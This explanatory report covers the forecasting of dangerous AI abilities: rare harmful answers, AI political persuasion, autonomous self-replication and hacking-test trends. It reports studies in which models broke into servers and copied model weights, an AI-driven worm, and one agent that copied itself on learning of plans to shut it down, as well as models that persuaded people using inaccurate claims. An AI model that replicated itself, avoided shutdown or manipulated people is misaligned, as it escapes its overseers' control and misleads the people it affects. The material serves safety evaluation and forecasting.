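In extreme-value theory, the largest values in a sample follow one of three distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line straight. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. A test of those 1,000 requests would probably produce no harmful answers, but extending the line gives a chance of about one in 460 for the most dangerous of 10,000 requests, one in 60 for 100,000, and one in 15 for a million.

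The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off, but most of the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error was under two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

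Jones and colleagues also forecast misconduct that nobody asks for. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the test sample had made the model favour the bad choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to such questions also may not match what it does when it is free to act.

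The researchers extrapolated to at most about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, whereas deployed models receive billions a day. Each forecast also covers only further requests to the same model. Further training can change the probability of any answer, so a developer has to draw a new sample from each new model. The method can expose a rare danger in a finished model before its release, but it cannot predict whether the next model will be more dangerous.

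## Persuasion

Among potentially dangerous AI abilities, persuasion has the best evidence of gradual growth. Researchers have tested it on tens of thousands of people. They measure it on a scale with no pass mark, so the scoring cannot produce a jump like the one exact-match scoring produced in arithmetic.

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to read a model's message or talk to a model, and others to a control group that encounters no persuasion. Everyone then rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. If the average rating is 58 in the first group and 50 in the control group, the model's effect is 8 percentage points. An average effect of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that one person in ten moved by 80.

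Nearly all of these experiments measure capability, because the researchers instruct the model to persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that earlier experiments did not track how often models resort to manipulation, which would measure propensity.

### A shallow curve for single messages

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 language models of very different sizes. The models wrote 720 messages on ten American political issues, and 25,982 people took part. The researchers fine-tuned the openly available models on the same data so that differences in post-training would not hide the effect of size. On average, a message from a model of typical size moved readers by almost 6 points.

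In the 2024 preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, they describe the effect of size with a simple formula:

effect = a + 1.26 × ln(N)

Here N is the number of parameters and a is a constant. Every doubling of N adds 0.87 points, whatever the starting size. Adding 10 billion parameters therefore gains 0.87 points for a model that already has 10 billion, but only 0.04 for a model with 300 billion. Formulas that allow the line to bend fitted no better. Qwen1.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which were then among the best models.

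Most of the gain seems to have come from basic competence. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each model out of three for writing coherently, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. They estimated that models scoring two or less persuaded nobody, and that persuasion rose steeply between 2.5 and three. Once they adjusted for this score, larger models were no longer significantly more persuasive. The best models already scored three, so the researchers expected that making models even larger would add little persuasiveness.

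They had not planned this analysis in advance, and the published version describes basic competence only as a "potential mediator" of the gain. Their forecast was also narrow, covering only people who read one message from a model not trained to persuade.

### Gains from conversation and post-training

A larger team that included three of the same researchers studied conversations in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published the year OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracks. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions, for nine minutes on average. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

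Scale again had a steady, modest effect. Each tenfold increase in training computation added 1.59 points, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. The result was similar, at 1.83 points, among open models that the researchers had post-trained identically. But the researchers found no reliable link between scale and persuasion among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways.

Other changes could matter more than scale:

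| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.6 |
| A hundred times as much | 3.2 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method (companies' own models) | 0.6 |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The GPT-4o result is the most instructive for forecasting. The researchers compared versions of the model from August 2024 and March 2025, which they believed to be equal in scale. A forecaster relying on the scaling curve would have expected no difference. Instead, the model gained 3.5 points in less than eight months, as much as the curve predicts from about 160 times as much computation.

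Outsiders with little money could produce a similar gain. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and this second model picked one. The 2025 preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that the method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o.

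A simpler method, fine-tuning the open models on 9,000 persuasive conversations, brought no significant gain, so a forecaster would have had to guess which new method would work. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning also made small models much more persuasive, though in artificial environments built from records of people persuading each other.

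The more persuasive models were often less accurate. Prompting the March version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. False claims seem to have been a by-product, since instructing a Llama model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims mattered, whether or not they were true. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. About 30% of the claims were inaccurate, up from 16%.

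Persuasion grew smoothly with scale, but scale alone was a poor guide to how persuasive the next model would be. The departures from the curve were limited. GPT-4o was already moderately persuasive before it became more so, and anyone who tested each release would have noticed the change. A group that trained a small open model in private could make the same gain without anyone testing it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also concludes that persuasiveness is increasing. However, its graph plots persuasion against training computation instead of release date and uses the same data as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, so the report adds no independent evidence of a trend over time.

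### Newer models against paid and expert persuaders

Comparisons with human persuaders give a rough idea of that trend. In the 2024 experiment with single messages, no model was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers who wrote messages for comparison. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against people who earned a bonus for success. Both tried to steer quiz players towards a chosen answer. Players picked that answer 68% of the time with Claude and 60% with a human. When the chosen answer was wrong, the figures were 46% and 35%.

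*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared newer models with real campaign advertising. In August 2025, conversations with four models raised the share of people who favoured lower college fees for illegal immigrants by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier study by a team including all three researchers used Claude 3.5 and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

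The hardest test so far ran from October 2025 to May 2026. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set six models against several groups of people, most of whom competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
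|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

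The models' advantage came from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Their checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the number of such claims closely predicted persuasion across all the groups.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* anticipated this result, arguing that AI could overtake even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information almost instantly. This successful forecast of a milestone came from understanding how persuasion worked, since the scaling curve included no data on debaters. However, the paper did not give a date, and the models it had already tested were probably close to that level.

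The evidence is weaker because Hackenburg led most of the large experiments and nearly all the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Chen and colleagues also used Prolific, but they found that the prompt to argue with facts, which had worked best in 2025, helped the Claude models and made OpenAI's much less persuasive. In their second experiment, GPT-5's effect was 20 points with a plain request to persuade and 11 with the prompt to use facts. A tester who reused the previous year's best prompt would have missed almost half of GPT-5's persuasive power.

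Their rankings also suggest that other test scores are an unreliable guide to persuasiveness. xAI's Grok 4 scored twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult exam across many subjects, yet it was the least persuasive of the four models in the second experiment. By contrast, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong correlation between general capability and persuasiveness, with reasoning models doing best. Both findings can be true if capability matters across a wide range of models while post-training determines the order among the best ones.

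### Personalisation and repeated conversations

Tailoring arguments to each person has added little to AI's persuasiveness in experiments, although many people expected AI to persuade this way. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 data about each reader and found that its tailored messages were no more persuasive than generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for tailoring either. The much larger experiments behind the table of gains detected an effect of under half a point on average and never above one point.

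The effect of personal targeting on persuasion is not quite settled. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes a 2024 experiment in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. Still, targeting is one of the weaker influences on persuasion, so anyone who watched only for improvements in it would have missed stronger ones.

Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from interaction, whereas interaction made GPT-4.5 52% more persuasive. The second result is more convincing because the sample was larger, but it concerns conversations of about ten minutes between strangers. The effects of such conversations fade. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up on the contest with the debaters five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.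 The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Repeated conversations might renew the effect or weaken it. Liu and colleagues found that Claude became less persuasive over the ten questions of their quiz, while human persuaders did not. But Claude was steering players towards wrong answers about half the time, so they had good reason to stop trusting it. None of these experiments followed people who talked to the same model every day for months, as some chatbot users do. If trust builds over such a period, the existing measurements are too low.

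### From opinions to actions

A model that is better at changing opinions may not be better at changing what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

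The researchers then compared versions of the persuader that used different models or strategies. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero in both experiments (0.05 and 0.18). Arguing with facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for winning signatures, although it still added 16 points, compared with 24 for a mixture of all the strategies.

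One reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed and needed prompting to sign. The comparison covered only eight strategies in one experiment and 15 model-prompt combinations in the other, so it could have missed a moderate correlation. Even so, a forecaster should not assume from the smooth curves for attitudes that a model with twice the effect on opinions has twice the effect on behaviour.

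Models can also beat professionals at changing behaviour. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

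### Close elections and serious acts

A smooth gain in AI's ability to persuade can have a sudden consequence. Suppose a campaign holds AI conversations with 10% of voters and persuades 2% of them to switch from one candidate to the other. This moves 0.2% of all votes and changes the margin by 0.4 points, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If the AI were twice as persuasive, the margin would change by 0.8 points. An opponent who was ahead by 0.6 points would win in the first case and lose in the second.

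In any single election, better persuasion doesn't change who wins until it shifts enough votes to overcome the margin. Across hundreds of elections, the number it could overturn grows gradually as persuasion improves. A forecaster can predict this growth much better than the result of one close race.

The example uses invented figures because attitude experiments do not provide the real ones. An average shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale does not mean that 13% of people changed their minds, let alone their votes. Conversations held long before election day would lose most of their effect by then, and the other side could use the same models.

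Reach matters as much as persuasive power. Doubling the share of voters who talk to the AI would change the margin by the same 0.8 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure usually varies far more than persuasiveness does. Their participants were paid to hold conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, which few voters would do for a campaign. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. If a company instructed a popular chatbot to favour one candidate, the chatbot's political influence could rise overnight without any gain in capability, and nobody could predict that rise from a curve of persuasion against scale.

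The experiments provide even less information about the risk that a model manipulates one person into a serious act, such as violence or betraying an employer. Researchers can't ethically test this, and persuading someone to make a small donation is a poor substitute. The average effect is also the wrong measure, because a model that barely influences most people might drastically affect a few who are isolated or unwell.

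Such cases could easily be too rare for an experiment to find. Suppose researchers had looked for serious acts among 77,000 participants, the number in the largest of these studies, and found none. The true rate could still be as high as one in 26,000, or almost 4,000 in a hundred million conversations. Reports from real users may reveal this kind of harm earlier than laboratory tests, because chatbots already hold far more conversations than any researcher could pay for.

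## Autonomous replication

In autonomous replication and adaptation, an AI system obtains computing resources, installs a working copy of itself on them and keeps operating without human help. Safety researchers worry about this because nobody could switch off all the scattered copies from one place. Unlike persuasion, replication is close to all-or-nothing, because a copy either works or it doesn't.

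Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, list what a system must be able to do:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- turn money or other resources into computing power
- install its own weights (another name for its parameters) and supporting software on new machines, and improve them
- notice when a strategy has failed and try another

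The test excludes the ability to break out of the developer's computers, so that it still gives some indication of the danger if someone leaks or steals a model's weights.

### Four agents and twelve tasks

Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals, which later became METR, built four agents by connecting versions of GPT-4 and Claude to software that let the models run commands on a computer. Each agent tried twelve tasks, all easier than replicating in the real world. The agents completed 9 of the 48 attempts, and all nine were on four simple tasks, such as finding a password in a set of files or looking up a figure on Wikipedia. No agent set up another language model on a rented server, though one got part of the way.

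The agents could often do single steps but couldn't finish a long task. One agent, which had to trick a consenting student into giving up a password, researched a different person with the same name and later got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web page. Another had to make sure its own software would restart after a crash. While checking its work, the agent ran a command that would have shut it down if the software on the test machine had been real.

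Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate, but they declined to say the same of the next generation. They knew of no evidence that results on tests like theirs improve continuously with scale. They also noticed that the released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned further to be more helpful and less harmful, completed a few more tasks than an earlier version. The released version could also read longer texts, so the fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer might bring a model closer to replicating while training it for something else.

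### Rising scores on separate steps

The UK AI Security Institute tracks the parts of replication separately with a set of tests called RepliBench. In one task, a model has to pass financial services' identity checks, and in another it has to buy computing time from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running.

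This is the best evidence that the ability to replicate grew over years. It is weaker evidence that each part of that ability grew gradually, because an average over 11 tasks can rise slowly even if each task goes abruptly from failure to success at a different time.

The average also obscures the stages where the models did poorly. The institute thought the models it tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing.

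### Copying to a machine that researchers supply

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University (2025) tested the later stages as one continuous task. They built agents from 32 models with public weights, told each agent to copy itself to a second machine, and gave it the login details for a service that provided one. An attempt counted as a success only if both the copied model and its agent software ran and responded.

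Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best two, built on models with 32 billion and 123 billion parameters, succeeded seven times each. An agent built on a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times.

No agent succeeded if its model scored below 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability. Pan and colleagues describe this as the point where replication "emerges", but ten attempts per agent are too few to locate a threshold. An agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten 35% of the time, so a gradual rise could produce the same pattern. The average number of milestones that agents passed, such as transferring the files, also rose with general ability.

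OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently tested stronger models on parts of the same task and found little risk. Pan and colleagues think that the companies' agent software didn't bring out everything the models could do. Pan and colleagues' test was also easier in some ways, because the agents didn't have to earn money or find a machine, and the files they copied included ready-made scripts for starting the model.

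Pan and colleagues infer from the models' release dates that the ability existed by June 2024. If so, models had it for months before anyone reported it.

### Break-in first, then copy

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, that made the task harder by adding a break-in. The model had to take control of a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a language model onto it, start the copy and check that it answered. The table gives the share of runs that reached each milestone, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

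| Model | Released | Took control of the server | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 96% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 91% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
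| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 94% | 81% | 33% | 33% |

All six models took control of the server in more than 90% of these runs, so the rise in the last column comes from better copying afterwards, not better hacking. Copying was the part of the work that the UK AI Security Institute had found weakest in 2025.

The Claude results include an early sign of the jump. Opus 4 copied the weights in 22% of runs, and Opus 4.5 did so in 86%. Complete success rose only from 2 runs in 36 to 6 in 37, which could be chance. Three months later, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 runs of 36, a rise too large to plausibly be chance.

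Most of that second rise came from a single step. Opus 4.5 started the copy in 26 runs but got an answer from it in only 6, or 23%. Opus 4.6 got an answer in 29 of 34, or 85%. Improving that step alone would have raised complete success from 16% to 60%. One hard step had held back the whole chain, and a forecaster who had the milestones for Opus 4.5 could have identified it but could not have told from them how soon a model would master it.

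OpenAI's earlier models showed no such sign. GPT-5.1 copied the weights less often than GPT-5 had, and it never produced a working copy in 85 runs, which puts its true success rate below about 3.5%. Four months later, GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third of its runs. Palisade tested no version between the two, so the success rate may have risen in smaller steps.

The success rates depend considerably on whether refusals are counted. GPT-5.4 refused the task in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 15% of all runs. Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of 40 and succeeded in 72% of all runs. These rates measure how often the models did what Palisade asked, while the higher rates that exclude refusals are closer to what the models were able to do.

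### Models that copied themselves

The Claude and GPT models did not replicate in the strict sense. They have no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, a public model from Alibaba. Palisade also tested public Qwen models that copied their own weights. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of the runs it didn't refuse, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33%, the same rate as GPT-5.4. These models used different agent software, so the comparison is rough.

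Parameter count was a poor predictor of these results. Two Qwen models with 35 billion parameters, one version apart, took control of the server in 36% and 81% of runs. Air and colleagues report that runs that failed in the copying stage usually ran out of working memory or time, which suggests that better agent software could raise the success rate without a better model.

A copy that cannot copy itself poses limited danger, so Palisade tested whether the copies could replicate further. Of the runs that started from successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B, 9% succeeded against a second server and 6% against a third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three more, in different countries, in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. One demonstration proves that this is possible but is little evidence of how often it would work.

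### Doubts about the tests

Air and colleagues list several ways their experiment was easier than the real world. Each server had one simple weakness and none of the usual defences, such as software that detects intruders. Palisade gave the models the server's address and made sure the server had graphics processors (GPUs) powerful enough to run a large language model. Few servers on the internet have such processors, and Air and colleagues think finding a vulnerable one would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The models also didn't have to earn money or keep a copy running while somebody tried to remove it, so the 81% covers only part of the 2023 definition.

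In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the consultant Jeff Watkins describes the experiment as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He doubts that a system as large as Claude Mythos could copy itself, given the resources it needs. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and a transfer of that size should look suspicious on a well-monitored network. Watkins is more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks.

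The objection about size is strong for the largest models but weaker for models like Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on a single processor. Air and colleagues reply that a copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically need ten days to detect an intruder. That comparison is a little unfair to defenders, because ten days is the median for all intrusions, and most intruders don't move a hundred gigabytes.

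Another objection is that Palisade instructed the models to replicate in every run, so the experiment measured their ability to replicate but not their tendency to do so unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously by the end of 2025. However, Pan and colleagues report a case in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned of plans to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. Air and colleagues cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when the work put them under pressure. Pan's and Zhang's teams both designed the situation to bring out the behaviour, so neither result indicates how often it would occur in ordinary use.

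### Results since June 2026

Two later studies tested smaller models, which matter because they can run on many more machines. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and let a language model small enough to run on a single GPU choose its actions. In 15 seven-day trials on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses, the worm took control of 23 machines on average and copied itself to 20. The longest chain of copies was seven generations.

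Earlier evaluations had rated models of this size as too weak for such work. Guan and colleagues suspect that the models could already reason well enough and mainly lacked technical knowledge, which the team's purpose-built software supplied. If they are right, part of the gain came from better software built around an existing type of model, and a forecaster who followed only new models and their test scores would have missed it.

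The worm's high success rate is not directly comparable with Palisade's figures. Copies on machines without a GPU sent their queries to a model on another infected machine, so they could skip the steps at which most of Palisade's runs had failed.

On 12 October, Anthropic published Zhou and Freeman's (2026) *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study of even more basic targets, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a much larger Chinese model, could complete the whole sequence, as could stronger models. The tests were simplified and, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, omitted some security steps.

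Palisade's result for Qwen3.6-27B, which is within that size range, doesn't necessarily contradict this. Qwen3.6-27B failed in two runs out of three, even on a server with a powerful processor, and language models are harder to run on household devices. A model with 9 billion parameters did get a language model working on eight of the nine types of hardware that Anthropic tried.

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. It is one of the few dated forecasts of a dangerous ability. It depends on small models getting better at combining steps, and complete success did not improve at a steady rate in Palisade's experiment, so small models could reach this level earlier or later than forecast. Zhou and Freeman expect replication on small devices to be slow, with the number of copies doubling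 over days. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to infect and to prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay".

### Gradual parts and sudden success

On the British tests, the success rate on the parts of replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in about two and a half years. The rate of complete success in Palisade's experiment rose much faster, from 16% to 81% between two Claude releases three months apart. The results are compatible because success on a long chain of steps can stay low until the weakest step improves.

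The date of the jump also depends on how much help the researchers gave. When they supplied a second machine and ready-made scripts, some models could copy themselves by mid-2024. When Claude had to break into a weak server first, it became reliable in early 2026. On household devices, small models had not managed it by October 2026. Someone who had run all of these tests since 2024 would have seen models pass the easier ones first, even though replication can look sudden on any single test. They would have had more than a year's warning before Opus 4.6, but would not have known when the jump would come.

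The British results also pointed in the right direction. They showed that models were already good at the early stages of replication but were held back by the later ones. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates their publication to 18 December 2025, about two months before Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Anthropic and OpenAI, meanwhile, had both lowered the status of replication in their safety frameworks.

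The record of harm would not have given a comparable warning. If somebody had set Opus 4.5 to replicate in the wild, in most attempts it would have broken into a machine and left a large file there, but the copy would not have responded. A victim who noticed would probably have reported an ordinary intrusion. The report would not have shown that the model was one step away from a working copy, and most victims have no reason to look for a copy of a model.

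Even the first successful copies might leave little trace. A population of copies grows only if each one makes more than one further copy, on average, before somebody removes it. Suppose each copy has time for five attempts. With a success rate of 16%, it makes 0.8 further copies on average, so a first generation of 100 shrinks to about 11 after ten generations. With a success rate of 24%, it makes 1.2, and the first 100 grow to about 620. These figures are invented, and real defenders would react as the copies spread. But an improvement of eight percentage points, small compared with the one between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, could turn an outbreak that would have died out unnoticed into one that keeps growing.

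## Hacking ability in tests, 2022 to 2026

Breaking in was the easy part of Palisade's replication test because Palisade had deliberately made the server weak. Other testers have measured how well models do against harder targets, and their results now cover several years.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 AI systems since November 2023, mostly models released from 2022 onwards. Many of its hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and use a weakness in a small practice system to reach hidden text. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them, from less than a year (apprentice) to more than ten years (expert).

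In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks. By late 2025, the best models completed 50%. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, no model could complete any expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The apprentice-level scores had shown much earlier that models were learning to hack, but they did not indicate how quickly models would improve at the hardest tasks.

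Some gains came without a new model. AISI spent two weeks improving the software that connects one leading model to its tools, and the model's success rate rose by almost 10 percentage points. The model also needed about 13% as many tokens as before to reach a success rate of 25%.

### A time horizon for hacking

AISI also converts its results into a time horizon, as METR does for software tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months. In a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and to more than an hour and a half at the faster rate.

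The two estimates may differ partly because they cover different periods. AISI's graph for the eight-month figure goes back to early 2023, and AISI described the figure as an upper bound. The 4.7-month figure covers only the months since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. METR's software horizons grew at a similar pace over the same period.

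AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did substantially better than even the faster of the two trends predicted. The institute could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, and its test had become too easy to measure how far above the trends they were.

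The main horizon figures are for an 80% success rate. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps results comparable across years. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. But newer models benefit more than older ones from extra tokens, so the limit probably makes growth look slower than it is for anyone willing to pay for longer runs. For example, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

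Those six are the only tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes them 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, a tester needs tasks long enough that the model fails. Without them, a curve that drops to 80% at 20 hours may fit the results about as well as one that drops to 80% at 200 hours.

AISI calculates its error bars by randomly resampling the tasks and runs 1,000 times and recalculating the horizon each time. When a sample contains almost no failures on long tasks, the horizon can be enormous, which is why the upper error bars for the two newest models are so wide. Six tasks are also too few to establish the lower end. Even if Mythos Preview could solve only 61% of hacking tasks of this length, there would be a 5% chance that it could solve all six in a random selection. AISI had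 few human timings for these tasks, which adds further uncertainty.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, to test whether models can combine their skills to carry out multi-step attacks. In its December 2025 trends report, AISI said models still struggled with these ranges. In one range, models increasingly completed the easiest of three stages but rarely completed the second or third, even when AISI tested each stage separately.

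The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, where AISI planted a route to the goal. It has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

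As a rough check on the arithmetic of chains, suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt. Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, would then be about 95% reliable on each step and finish the whole range in 22% of attempts. Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, would finish in 46%. Opus 4.6 actually never finished, and Mythos Preview finished 30% of the time, so some of the later steps were probably harder than average. A forecaster who applied this simple formula to Opus 4.6 would have expected complete attacks slightly too early, which is a much better error for a safety team than expecting none.

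AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* similarly reports continued improvement on short tests (capture-the-flag challenges) and significant improvement on long ones (multi-step attacks). Steady gains on single steps can produce that pattern without any sudden change in the model.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The rise from three completions to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance with so few attempts. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because every other model had failed all its attempts there. Both checkpoints had the same public name, so someone who tracked only releases would have missed the change.

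GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that the gains were not confined to one model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Two companies reached the same point within weeks, so a fluke in one training run is a less likely explanation.

### Building exploits and finding flaws

GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests, and its release caused no catastrophe, so sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index and fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), which would not have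 reached its score until about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI gives two reasons why the models had looked closer than they were. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Several of the tests were also saturated. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks in one of them, CyberGym, were described too vaguely to solve fairly, so even a perfect model would be expected to score only about 95%. Two models can both score close to such a ceiling even when one is far better than the other. The gap became clear after researchers released harder tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

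Much of Mythos Preview's lead on the index comes from two tests, AISI's ranges and a test on financial programs. Most of the tests in the index measure how well a model develops exploits, which are working ways to take advantage of software flaws. Developing an exploit is a different skill from finding the flaw. Epoch AI considers the jump in exploit development clear. Anthropic's own tests support this, since earlier models could rarely build the most serious kind of exploit and Mythos Preview often could.

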